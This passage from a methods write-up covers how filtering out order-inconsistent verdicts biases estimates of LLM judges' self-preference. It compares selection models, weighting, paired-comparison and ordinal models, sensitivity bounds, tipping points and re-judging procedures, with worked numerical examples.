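| X | Education, experience | Authorship, quality gap, length difference |
| Z | The same, plus young children | The same, plus something that affects only consistency |
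| Correlation of v and ε | Unrecorded traits that affect both work and pay | Unrecorded features that affect both consistency and the winner |

The first step is to estimate what made a pair likely to survive the filter, which requires a record of the dropped pairs and their features. If a team publishes only its consistent pairs, nobody else can make this estimate.

A judge chooses between two responses, so the selection model for wages doesn't apply directly. *The demand for deductibles in private health insurance* (Van de Ven and van Praag, 1981) uses a version for yes-or-no outcomes. This version jointly estimates one probit equation for whether the outcome is observed, another for the outcome itself, and the correlation ρ between their error terms. Stata's *heckprobit* command fits this model.

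Researchers often use the wrong version of Heckman's method. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used it. Several added a correction term to a model of a yes-or-no outcome, although the two-step method has no simple equivalent for such outcomes. Fewer than a quarter used a probit model in the first step, and only three clearly used the inverse Mills ratio.

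### A variable that changes consistency but not preference

The model works best with a variable that affects whether a case is kept but not the outcome, which economists call an exclusion restriction. In the wage example, having young children may affect whether a woman works without affecting what an employer would pay her. The analyst can then compare groups of working women who have similar earning power but differ in how likely they were to have jobs. If the groups' average wages differ, selection is probably the reason.

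Without such a variable, λ depends on the same information as the outcome equation. It differs from a linear combination of the variables in that equation only because it is curved, and the curve is nearly straight except at extreme values. Bushway and colleagues cite studies in which the correction term had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the seriousness of the crime, which made their effects almost impossible to separate. The version of the model for yes-or-no outcomes may not produce an estimate at all.

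For an LLM judge, most things that predict consistency also affect preference. Human quality ratings predict both which pairs a judge will reverse and which response will win. So does length, if the judge has a length bias. Switching judges changes the preferences as well as the slot pull. Raising the temperature makes verdicts less consistent and also weakens the measured preference. In the logistic model, doubling the temperature halves both θ and δ.

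Letting a judge reason more is no better, since Won and colleagues found that reasoning can turn a nearly even split into a firm preference.

The best candidate is an order cue that the team varies at random. For example, some prompts could label the responses "A" and "B" and others "1" and "2", or some could include an instruction that draws attention to whichever response comes first. The cue must stay with its slot when the order is swapped, so that it then applies to the other response, and both orders of a pair must use the same version.

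Randomisation ensures that pairs with a strong cue and pairs with a weak cue are alike on average, but the cue itself could still change the judge's preferences. If an instruction describes the first response as an earlier draft, the judge may look for improvements in the second. A plain label is safer, but it may change the slot pull too little to be useful. A team would have to try several cues and measure how much each changes the retention rate.

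### Why the model can miss the filter's effect

Even with a perfect cue, Heckman's model would not match how consistency filtering selects pairs. The model has a single threshold, so anything that raises Zα + v makes a case more likely to be kept. A judge is consistent when it strongly prefers *either* response, so consistency filtering has two thresholds and drops the pairs that fall between them.

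Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's in each pair. Its preference for its own answer is normally distributed across pairs, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, where 0 means indifference. The judge is consistent only when this preference is above 1 or below -1.

| | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| Judge prefers its own answer | 59.9% |
| Picks its own answer in both orders | 22.7% |
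| Picks the other answer in both orders | 10.6% |
| Inconsistent | 66.8% |

The filter raises the win rate of the judge's own answer from the correct 59.9% to 68.2%. Suppose the analyst chooses the target in each pair by tossing a coin and records who wrote it. An unrecorded advantage for the target makes a consistent verdict more likely when the target is the judge's own answer, and less likely by the same amount when it is the other answer. The two effects cancel, so the estimated correlation is zero. The analyst would conclude that selection is harmless and report 68.2%.

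This depends on how she defines the target. If the target is always the judge's own answer, the effects do not cancel in this example. With a cue that sometimes lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.5, Heckman's model for yes-or-no outcomes would give about 59%, which is nearly right. But on real benchmarks the judge's own answer is better on some pairs and worse on others, so the effects cancel again. An estimated correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that the filter did no harm.

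Standard selection models assume that unrecorded influences on selection add to the recorded ones, as Huber and Mellace (2014) describe in *Testing exclusion restrictions and additive separability in sample selection models*. This assumption fails in the example because the same unrecorded advantage can push one pair past a threshold and pull another back from one. Huber and Mellace offer a joint test of this assumption and the exclusion restriction, and a team should run it before fitting the model.

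No published study appears to have fitted Heckman's model, or the version for yes-or-no outcomes, to the verdicts of LLM judges.

### Problems when many cases are missing

The assumption of a normal distribution matters more as the share of missing cases grows. Winship and Mare describe work on the simplest problem, estimating an average when values beyond a limit are missing. Wrongly assuming a normal distribution causes little error if 75% of the sample is complete. If less than half is complete, the error is substantial in almost every case, and it can be substantial even when the true distribution is close to normal.

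Awuni and colleagues' family preference panel kept 44.6% of its pairs, and its Gemma judge kept 21.2%. These results are for a different model and do not transfer exactly, but they suggest that a selection model would be least reliable for the judges whose bias estimates most need correction.

Winship and Mare also discuss a test of a related correction against randomised experiments on job training. The experiments gave reliable estimates of how much training raised wages, and researchers compared these with corrected estimates from ordinary survey data. The corrected estimates were closer to the experimental results than those from plain regression, but they often differed substantially from the experimental results and depended on which variables the selection equation included. The samples were small, so the test is not decisive.

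In *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, Puhani (2000) recommends checking how closely λ is related to the other variables before choosing a method. If the relation is weak, estimating both equations together is best, though the two-step method also gives reasonable results. If it is strong, a plain regression on the kept cases is the most robust of the simple options.

For a judge, that last option is the filtered estimate adjusted for recorded features. Economists resort to it because they have no wage data for women without jobs, but an evaluation team has better options because it has two verdicts for every pair it dropped.

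A small difference between corrected and uncorrected estimates does not show that selection is unimportant either. Researchers often draw that conclusion, but Bushway and colleagues object that it assumes the correction was valid. For the firm judge above, the correction changes nothing, even though the filter has exaggerated the preference by 8 percentage points.

### Varying the slot pull as a test

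An order cue is more useful for detecting selection bias than for correcting it. Heckman describes a symptom that suggests how to detect it. If women with young children seem to earn less in a sample of working women, the reason may be that the number of children affects who works, not what employers pay. Its apparent effect on wages would then be a sign of selection.

The slot cue can play the same part. In the logistic model, the filtered odds are e^(2θ) for any slot pull, provided that every pair has the same preference. The steps are:

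1. Randomly assign each pair to a weak or a strong cue.
2. Judge the pair in both orders with that cue.
3. Compare the retention rates, to confirm that the cue worked.
4. Compare the filtered win rates.

If the filtered win rates differ by more than chance would explain, the cue has probably changed which kinds of pairs pass the filter. In the earlier example with preferences of 2 and −1, the filtered win rate rose from 0.607 with no slot pull to 0.665 with a pull of 2. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power takes roughly 2,100 pairs for each cue. Judging the same pairs with both cues might require fewer.

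A difference is not proof, however, because the filtered win rate can change even when all the pairs are identical. The earlier judge that decides afresh each time chooses by slot half the time and otherwise picks the target with a probability of 60%, which gives a filtered win rate of 63%. The rate would be 69% if it never chose by slot and 61% if it did so 80% of the time. It changes because this judge's slot pull and its preference do not combine additively in log-odds. Repeating some prompts unchanged would help to rule out this explanation.

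The test can also miss real selection. If half the pairs have a preference of 1 and half have a preference of −1, the filtered win rate stays at 50% for any slot pull. The test is less likely to miss selection when run separately on pairs where people prefer the target and pairs where they prefer the other response.

### Weighting the pairs that survive

Winship and Mare note that a simpler approach is appropriate when selection depends only on recorded features. One such approach, inverse-probability weighting, gives more weight to the kinds of pairs that the filter usually removes. Let π be the estimated chance that a pair with given features is consistent, and let *y* be 1 if the target won and 0 if it lost. Then

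weighted win rate = sum of y/π ÷ sum of 1/π

where both sums cover the consistent pairs. In the earlier example with 100 coding pairs and 100 maths pairs, the filter kept 50 and 90. Each surviving coding pair counts as 2 and each maths pair as 1.11, which moves the estimate from 57% to the correct 60%.

Weighting becomes unreliable when almost no pairs of some kind survive the filter. Suppose a benchmark has 500 close pairs and 500 clear pairs, and the judge decides 2% of the close pairs and 90% of the clear ones consistently. The filter keeps 10 close pairs and 450 clear ones. Weighting counts each of the 10 close pairs as 50, so they determine half the estimate. The 460 surviving pairs give about as much precision as 39 equally weighted ones, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points when the win rate is near one half.

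Those 10 pairs are also unlikely to resemble the 490 they represent. People rated all 500 as close, but the judge had a strong enough preference on these 10 to choose the same response twice. Some teams cap extreme weights to reduce the random error, but capping restores part of the original bias.

Even with plenty of pairs, weighting corrects only the mix, which is why it gave 0.611 instead of 0.598 for the logistic judge with self-preference. Halving the log-odds in each group before averaging removes the remaining error:

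- Where the judge's own response is better, 0.95 becomes 0.82.
- Where it is worse, 0.27 becomes 0.38.

The average is then 0.598, but only because this artificial judge has independent verdicts and the same preference on every pair in a group.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Averaging the judge's probabilities over the two orders keeps every pair and needs no model of selection, but it still pulls preferences towards one half when the judge favours a slot. Averaging the log-odds avoids this if the slot's effect adds to the judge's preference on that scale. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the average probability was 0.60. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85, which average 0.67, or a probability of 0.66.

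Log-odds are very sensitive to probabilities near 0 or 1. If the first probability were 0.9999 instead of 0.9, the average probability would be 0.65 but the log-odds method would give 0.98. Judges often report near-certainty, so a team that uses log-odds should check whether a few extreme values drive the result.

### Splitting a verdict into preference and slot bias

Graded verdicts offer a similar method when probabilities are not available. Gondara and colleagues had judges rate each comparison from +2, a strong win for the response in the first slot, to −2, a strong win for the other. If *q* is the preference for the target and *b* is the slot bias, then

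verdict with target first = b + q

verdict with target second = b − q

Therefore, *q* is half the difference between the two verdicts, and *b* is half their sum. If the judge gives +2 with the target first and +1 with the target second, it has chosen the first slot both times, and a filter would drop the pair. But these formulas give a preference of 0.5 for the target and a slot bias of 1.5, so the pair still provides some evidence.

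Gondara and colleagues tested whether *q* reflects quality by comparing it with GPT-4's scores for 500 responses per judge. The correlation was 0.44 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for Qwen and 0.10 for Nemotron, which had the strongest slot bias. So removing the average slot bias did not make Nemotron a good judge, because its remaining preferences were only weakly related to GPT-4's scores.

The method assumes that the steps on the scale are equal and that slot bias adds to preference. The second assumption can fail at the ends of the scale. If the true preference is 2 and the slot bias is 1, the first verdict should be +3, but the judge can give only +2. The second verdict is −1, so the estimated preference is 1.5 instead of 2. With plain win-or-lose verdicts, an inconsistent pair always gives *q* = 0, and the method becomes half credit.

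### Paired-comparison models with an order term

When a judge compares many pairs of models, the analyst can estimate the effect of order from all of them together. The extension of the Bradley–Terry model by Davidson and Beaver gives the first competitor an advantage, like that of a football team playing at home. With a further term for authorship, the log-odds that the first response wins are

strength of first − strength of second + δ + self-preference

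where the last term is positive if the judge wrote the first response, negative if it wrote the second and absent otherwise. An inconsistent pair contributes two verdicts, one win for each response, and both help to estimate the strengths and δ. The package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) can fit an order effect of this kind. As in the other models, separating self-preference from strength requires several judges or an outside measure of quality.

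The simplest version assumes that the slot pull is the same for every pair and that the strength gap between two models is the same for every prompt. The second assumption is more doubtful, since one model may write the better answer to one question and the worse answer to the next. The R package can include random effects, which allow for variation that the recorded features do not explain. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) relaxes the first assumption.

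### Treating a reversal as a middle category

An ordinal model includes the two thresholds that Heckman's model lacks. It treats each pair as having one of three ordered outcomes: the target wins twice, the verdicts conflict, or the other response wins twice. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) presents models for such ordered scales, for example strong preference, weak preference and no preference. These models can also allow for dependence between judgments by the same rater.

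The 100-pair example has 40 consistent wins, 20 consistent losses and 40 reversals. If preferences follow a normal curve and the thresholds are equally far from zero, the model's estimate of the target's order-free win rate is about 62%. This is slightly above the 60% from counting each reversal as half a win and well below the 67% from dropping reversals.

The model uses one outcome per pair, so it does not treat the two verdicts as independent. But it assigns about 22 of the 40 reversals to the target, and that figure comes from the assumed normal curve, since the data alone would fit any number from 0 to 40.

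### How the methods compare

The next table shows the results of applying the methods to three artificial judges. The first two are logistic judges with a slot pull of 1. The first has a mild preference of 0.4 on every pair, and the second has a preference of 2 on half the pairs and −1 on the other half. The third is the firm judge from the discussion of Heckman's model. "One order term" means fitting a single preference and a single slot pull to all the verdicts.

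| Method | Same preference on every pair | Preferences of 2 and −1 | Firm judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order-free win rate | 0.599 | 0.575 | 0.599 |
| Drop inconsistent pairs | 0.690 | 0.625 | 0.682 |
| Half credit | 0.578 | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Average log-odds in each pair | 0.599 | 0.575 | Not usable |
| One order term | 0.599 | 0.583 | 0.612 |
| Three ordered outcomes | 0.612 | 0.587 | 0.599 |

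Some of these results are exact only because the artificial judge matches the method's assumptions. For example, averaging log-odds must succeed for a logistic judge, and it fails for the firm judge because that judge's probabilities are all 0 or 1. In the other cases, which are more informative, every method that keeps all the pairs comes within 0.04 of the correct value, while the filter misses by 0.05 to 0.09.

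Half credit is the only one of these methods that always pulls a pair's preference towards one half, so a team that wants to avoid exaggerating a bias may prefer it. If the judge often reverses its verdicts, the order-term and three-outcome models will usually come closer to the true preference, and a large disagreement between them would show that the result depends on the assumed shape of the preferences.

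### Corrections against human labels

Methods in several recent papers use a sample of human labels to correct LLM judges. They address the judges' disagreement with people, not the loss of inconsistent pairs.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978 for medical tests. Let *p* be the share of responses that the judge marks as correct. Let q₁ be the share of truly correct responses that it marks as correct, and q₀ the share of incorrect ones that it marks as incorrect. The corrected accuracy is

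(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the judge accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, the uncorrected score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. The same formula can correct a win rate, using human preferences as the standard for which response is better.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative. In its basic form, the analyst measures the judge's average error on the human-labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's average score. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues prove that this gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples.

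Neither method restores pairs that a filter has removed. In the earlier example of a logistic judge with self-preference, the judge's own response was better in 50% of all pairs and 59% of the kept pairs. A perfect correction of the kept verdicts would give 59%, which is correct for the kept pairs but too high for all pairs.

The corrections also have a different goal: they aim to remove the judge's self-preference from the score so that a team can tell which model is better. Measuring self-preference requires knowing how the judge responds to authorship, and a score corrected to match human opinion no longer contains that information.

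Self-preference can also undermine the correction. Suppose a judge grades its own answers and another model's, and each model is right half the time. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both models, but it accepts 40% of its own wrong answers and only 30% of the other model's. The uncorrected scores are 65% for itself and 60% for the other model. If a team estimates the judge's error rates from the other model's answers and applies them to both, the corrected scores are 58% and 50%, so the correction widens the false gap from 5 points to 8.

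*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that errors from this kind of sharing grow as the judge gets worse, because the formula divides them by q₀ + q₁ − 1. On a set of biology questions, two judges graded Qwen 2.5's answers much more reliably than Gemma 3's, and a shared correction produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them.

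## Sensitivity analyses for an evaluation pipeline

Any estimate of what a judge would have preferred on the dropped pairs requires an assumption about those pairs. A sensitivity analysis varies that assumption and shows how much the result changes. The simplest versions need no new verdicts.

### Each rule is a guess about the dropped pairs

Take again the 100 pairs in which the judge picks the target twice in 40, picks the other response twice in 20 and reverses in 40. Let *w* be the share of the 40 inconsistent pairs that the target would win if order had no influence. Then

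order-free win rate = 0.40 + 0.40w

| Assumption about the inconsistent pairs | w | Target's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The other response would win them all | 0% | 40% |
| The target would win a quarter | 25% | 50% |
| They would split evenly (half credit) | 50% | 60% |
| They would split like the consistent pairs (dropping) | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| The target would win them all | 100% | 80% |

An analyst who applies the filtered 66.7% to the whole set assumes that the target would also win 66.7% of the dropped pairs. That assumption is doubtful if reversals occur mostly on close pairs, where the true split may be nearer to even. The ordered three-outcome model described earlier puts *w* at about 55%.

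The extremes of 40% and 80% are called worst-case bounds. *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) traces such bounds to statisticians in the 1950s and credits Manski with popularizing them in economics. No narrower range is possible without a further assumption. The width equals the share of pairs the filter drops, so using a judge that reverses less often narrows the range, but using a larger benchmark does not.

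The bounds also hold if some consistent verdicts were due to chance. Suppose that on each pair, the order-free chance of picking the target lies between the judge's chances in the two orders. The chance of picking the target in both orders is at most the smaller of those two chances, and the chance of picking it in at least one order is no less than the larger. The order-free win rate therefore lies between 40% and 80%.

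Further assuming that position never biases the judge towards the second slot halves the range, because the order-free rate must then lie between the two single-order win rates, here 50% and 70%. Under this assumption, the 10 pairs in which the judge picked the second slot both times would have to be noise, which could be tested by repeating those pairs.

### The tipping point

The target's apparent advantage vanishes when *w* is 25%. In general, if *T* is the share of all pairs that the target wins twice and *r* is the retention rate, the win rate is 50% when

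w = (0.5 − T) / (1 − r)

If *T* is above one half, the judge prefers the target overall, no matter what it would have chosen on the dropped pairs. In *Enhanced Tipping-Point Displays*, Liublinska and Rubin credit this kind of analysis to Yan and colleagues (2009) and design graphs to display it for studies that compare two treatments.

Published counts are often enough to find the tipping point. In Wang and colleagues' ranking of research proposals, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both orders on about 45% of pairs, so it keeps its lead unless it would win fewer than about 14% of the order-sensitive pairs. Its lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 has no tipping point, because it would win about 90% of pairs even if it lost every order-sensitive one.

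The order-free rate can also be compared with a benchmark other than 50%. In the earlier case of Claude 3.5 Haiku judging its own answers against Llama's, the benchmark is the reference judgment's 88.0%, and Claude's order-free rate exceeds it only if *w* is above 78%. Half credit puts *w* below 78% and filtering puts it above, so the two methods gave opposite answers about Claude's self-preference.

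Whether a tipping point is plausible depends on outside evidence, such as blind human ratings of the dropped pairs. If people prefer the target on half of them, a *w* of 25% would mean that the judge is biased against the target on those pairs. Sampling error also makes the result more fragile than the tipping point alone suggests. With only 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate reaches 50% once *w* falls to about 44%.

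Coppock and colleagues describe the same uncertainty differently, by assuming that a fraction δ of the missing cases have the least favorable outcome and the rest resemble the observed ones. (This δ is unrelated to slot pull.) In the 100-pair example, the advantage disappears when δ is 0.625, so 25 of the 40 dropped pairs would have to go against the target. Some teams may find δ easier to discuss than *w*.

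### Comparing two judges

A self-preference estimate usually compares two judges, and each has its own unknown share. Suppose the judge in the example wrote the target responses. An outside judge sees the same 100 pairs, picks the target twice in 40, picks the other response twice in 40 and reverses in 20. Write *a* for the author's share of dropped pairs that the target would win, and *b* for the outside judge's. The self-preference is

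(0.40 + 0.40a) − (0.40 + 0.20b) = 0.40a − 0.20b

Giving inconsistent judgments half credit produces an estimate of 10 percentage points, while filtering them out produces 17. The worst-case bounds run from −20 to +40 points. The width of this range is the share of pairs on which one judge reversed its verdict plus the same share for the other judge. If each judge reversed on half its pairs, the range would be 100 points wide.

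| | b = 25% | b = 50% | b = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 25% | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| a = 50% | +15 | +10 | +5 |
| a = 75% | +25 | +20 | +15 |

The self-preference is zero whenever *b* is twice *a*. A team should not assume the two shares are equal, because the judges reverse on different pairs and self-preference would raise *a*.

These ranges may be too wide to be useful, and agreement among more judges will not necessarily narrow them. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) makes a similar point about panels of models that label data. Without assuming that the models' errors are independent, an analyst can generally only bound the quantity of interest, and needs outside validation to learn more.

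### Trimming bounds

A method from economics often gives a much narrower range. Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, applied it to Job Corps, a US training program that admitted applicants at random for the study. The program affected who had a job, and wages are visible only for people with jobs. Lee calculated what share of the employed trainees had jobs because of the program, then removed that share of them, starting from either the highest or the lowest wages. Comparing the remaining trainees with the employed people in the control group gives a lower and an upper bound on the program's effect on wages.

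For LLM judges, being consistent takes the place of having a job. Suppose the author keeps 60 pairs, of which the target wins 40, and an outside judge keeps 50 and splits them evenly. The share to trim from the author's pairs is

(0.60 − 0.50) / 0.60 = 1/6

If all 10 pairs are wins for the target, removing them leaves it with 30 wins in 50 pairs, or 60%; if all 10 are losses, it has 40 wins in 50, or 80%. The self-preference is therefore between 10 and 30 percentage points, but only on the pairs that both judges decide consistently.

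In the Job Corps data, worst-case bounds on the wage effect after four years ran from about −75% to +80%. With trimming, Lee could reject effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%.

The method gains this precision by assuming that the treatment affects selection in only one direction. For example, Job Corps may help people into work, but it must not put others out of work. Self-preference can violate this assumption by making some pairs consistent and others inconsistent. In the earlier table where an author and an outside judge each kept 60 pairs, they had only 50 in common. Because their retention rates are equal, the method trims nothing and estimates self-preference at exactly 17 points, even though the true difference on the 50 shared pairs is zero.

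Lee also describes bounds by Zhang and Rubin that do not need the one-direction assumption, but these are informative only if the two retention rates add up to more than 100%, and they may not be even then. If both rates are 60%, as few as 20% of the pairs might be retained for both judges, and the target could have won all or none of them. If both rates are 90%, at least 80% of the pairs must be retained for both, and the bounds become useful.

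Teams can usually avoid trimming by having two judges assess the same pairs and checking which pairs both judged consistently. Trimming is mainly useful when the judges saw different random sets of pairs, or when a paper includes only totals.

### How strong would the selection have to be?

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they study only part of a population. Smith and VanderWeele (2019), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, calculate how much a hidden factor could distort a ratio between two groups. Applied to an author and an outside judge, the method needs four numbers, two for each judge:

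- the most that the factor could multiply the target's win rate with each judge;
- for the author, how many times more common some value of the factor could be among kept pairs than among dropped ones;
- for the outside judge, how many times more common some value could be among dropped pairs than among kept ones.

If a judge's two numbers are *x* and *y*, its bounding factor is

B = xy / (x + y − 1)

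The filtered ratio is at most the true ratio multiplied by both judges' factors. Smith and VanderWeele illustrate this with a study that linked the Zika virus to microcephaly, a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small. The study missed pregnancies that ended early, and access to medical care might have affected both whether a pregnancy ended early and the risk of microcephaly. If the ratios are 2 and 1.7 for infected women and 2 and 1.5 for others, the bias is at most a factor of 1.51, so the study's odds ratio of 73.1 would still be at least 48.4 after correction.

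Findings about judges are much less secure, because the ratios are smaller. A filtered win rate of 66.7% with the author and 50% with an outside judge gives a ratio of only 1.33. The method includes a formula for the smallest value that all four numbers would need to reach, if they were equal, to explain a ratio *R* away completely:

√R + √(R − √R)

For a ratio of 1.33, this is about 1.6. Quality alone could affect the outcome that strongly. In the earlier logistic example, the outside judge picks the target 73% of the time when it is better and 27% of the time when it is worse, a ratio of 2.7.

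The method also needs an independence condition. Among pairs with the same value of the hidden factor, the judge's preferences must be the same on the kept pairs as on the dropped ones. Human quality ratings alone are unlikely to satisfy this condition, since the filter in the earlier logistic example changed the win rate even among pairs with the same quality gap. Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum (2025), in *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias*, call the condition strong for many real applications. They also warn that the bounds can become too wide to be informative when many variables affect selection.

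They improve the bounds by using the retention rate, which an evaluation team knows. The lower bound for one judge's win rate is

filtered win rate × (r + (1 − r) / B)

The method connects to the tipping point if an analyst chooses the order-free preference itself as the hidden factor, which automatically satisfies the independence condition. For values of *w* below the filtered rate of 0.667, *B* is then 0.667/*w*, and the formula becomes 0.40 + 0.40*w*. The bounding factor is therefore most useful when a team suspects a particular cause, such as a difference in length, and has evidence about its strength. Otherwise, varying *w* is simpler. The SelectionBias package for the statistical language R, available on CRAN, calculates the original and improved bounds.

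### Judging the dropped pairs again

New verdicts can replace some of the guesswork. A single swap cannot separate noise from slot-following, and the instability score in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* combines the two for this reason. Repeating each order separates them:

| Target chosen when first | Target chosen when second | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Slot-following |
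| 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Noise |
| 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Preference for the target, with some slot pull or noise |

Five repeats per order are usually enough to recognize strict slot-following. A judge that tosses a fair coin would pick the same slot in all 10 verdicts for only about one pair in 500, compared with one in 32 for three repeats per order. The team should exclude the original two verdicts from this count, since it selected the pair for their conflict. It should also repeat some of the pairs it kept, because a coin-tossing judge gives consistent verdicts half the time.

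Suppose 10 of the 40 dropped pairs turn out to be noisy, and the target wins 60% of the repeated verdicts on them. The other 30 are slot-following. The win rate is now

0.40 + 0.06 + 0.30w

so the worst-case range shrinks from 40–80% to 46–76%, and the tipping point falls from 25% to 13%. Repetition cannot reveal what the judge would prefer on the 30 slot-following pairs, however many times the team runs them.

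A team with many dropped pairs can run the judge again on a random sample of them. Coppock and colleagues recommend this approach, called double sampling, for people who do not answer a survey. The follow-up must measure the same thing as the original question. Rerunning an identical prompt does this if the model has not changed, but letting the judge reason for longer may not, since reasoning can change its preferences.

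This check is still needed when average repeatability is high. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 assessed 774 agent runs eight times each from identical input, and all eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the runs. The disagreements were concentrated on the distinction behind the study's main result. Resampling the verdicts changed the main rates by less than one percentage point, so the disagreements did little harm in this case.

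### A simulated judge with no self-preference

A team can also find out what its filter does to a judge known to be unbiased, by simulating one:

1. Estimate the quality gap in each pair from human ratings or outside judges.
2. Estimate the real judge's slot pull, and how often it changes its verdict on a repeated prompt.
3. Generate verdicts in both orders for a simulated judge that has the same slot pull and noise but no self-preference.
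4. Apply the real filter and calculate the estimate. Repeat this many times.

Control pairs can help estimate position bias. Soumik built 200 pairs that an unbiased judge should rate as ties. In 50 of them, the two responses are identical, so any preference must come from position or chance.

The next table shows a simulation of an author with a slot pull of 2 and an outside judge with a slot pull of 1. The quality gap is 2 on half the pairs and −1 on the other half. Each figure is the win rate of the author's responses when the author judges minus their win rate when the outside judge does, in percentage points.

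| Author's self-preference (log-odds) | Order-free difference | Full-data difference | Filtered difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | −1.1 | +3.9 |
| 0.25 | +3.8 | +2.1 | +11.1 |
| 0.50 | +7.6 | +5.1 | +17.2 |

Even with no self-preference, the filter produces a difference of 3.9 points. To correct a real result, the team should simulate several levels of self-preference and see which one reproduces the observed counts, rather than subtract 3.9. The filter also enlarges real self-preference, so if the team observed 11.1 points and subtracted 3.9, the remaining 7.2 would still be almost twice the correct 3.8.

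The answer depends on how realistic the simulated judge is. If it reverses its verdicts much more or less often than the real judge, or varies much more on repeated prompts, the team needs a different simulation.

A test that shuffles real data doesn't require a model of the judge. Awuni and colleagues ran 5,000 permutations within prompts to see what scores would arise by chance, and obtained a p-value of 0.0002 for their overall family preference. The same test showed that the simpler score described earlier was flawed, because it still made strong families look biased after the shuffling.

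### Running many reasonable analyses

The rule for inconsistent pairs is one of several choices that can change an estimate. Awuni and colleagues estimated family preference in 72 ways, varying the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. Every estimate was positive, and they ranged from 0.039 to 0.231 with a median of 0.105, so the main estimate of 0.067 is toward the low end.

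Most of the high values probably come from how ties were treated. Changing only the prompts gave 0.039 with one benchmark and 0.077 with the other two combined, and using smaller judges gave 0.046, none of which is close to the median.

The analyses share most of their data, so 72 positive results do not count as 72 independent confirmations. The range of results is not a confidence interval, and the median depends on which analyses are included. If most of them drop reversals, the median will mostly reflect that filter. A team should choose which analyses to include before seeing the results and show the filtered ones separately.

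Sensitivity analyses should also vary the choice of judges. In the same study, adding a judge from one candidate's family changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

### A reporting procedure and its costs

The costs below are for 1,000 pairs, an author and one outside judge. They are based on Soumik, who paid about $0.001 per pair with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4 for a method that judges each pair in both orders. Costs will differ for other models and longer responses.

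1. **Fix the quantity and the rule.** Before collecting verdicts, write down what the estimate should measure, such as the difference between the author's and the outside judge's order-free win rates over all pairs. Also state how the main analysis will treat reversals and ties. This costs only time.
2. **Judge every pair in both orders with both judges.** This takes 4,000 verdicts, or about $2 to $30. Half of that pays for the second order and half of it for the outside judge.
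3. **Publish the outcome counts.** For each judge, give the number of pairs with each combination of verdicts, including combinations with a tie. Show pairs with and without the judge's own response separately, and split them by which response people prefer if ratings exist. The counts are free, but human ratings may cost more than everything else combined.
4. **Report the filtered and full-data estimates side by side,** with retention rates and confidence intervals. This needs no new data.
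5. **Add the worst-case bounds and the tipping point.** For two judges, give a grid like the one above. A spreadsheet is enough.
6. **Collect new verdicts if the conclusion is still in doubt.** Repeating 100 dropped and 100 kept pairs five times in each order takes 2,000 verdicts per judge, or about $1 to $15. A simulation costs almost nothing to run but may take a day or two to build and check.

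The filter cannot reverse a single judge's preference, so agreement between that judge's filtered and full-data win rates is not extra evidence of a bias. However, the filtered and full-data estimates of a difference between two judges can have opposite signs. This is most likely because one judge reverses its judgments much more often than the other, so the team should compare the judges' retention rates before interpreting either estimate.

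If the worst-case bounds exclude zero, the direction of the bias is known apart from sampling error, even if its size is uncertain. If the bounds include zero only under implausible assumptions about the dropped pairs, the team can report a probable bias and name those assumptions. If plausible assumptions give both positive and negative estimates, the team should report that the direction is unresolved.

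Repeated verdicts help to choose between conflicting estimates of the size of the bias. If most reversals are noise, the average over repeated verdicts is a good estimate for those pairs. If most reversals occur because the evaluator favors whichever answer is in a particular position, the average gives half credit to preferences that nobody has observed, and a range is more accurate than either estimate.
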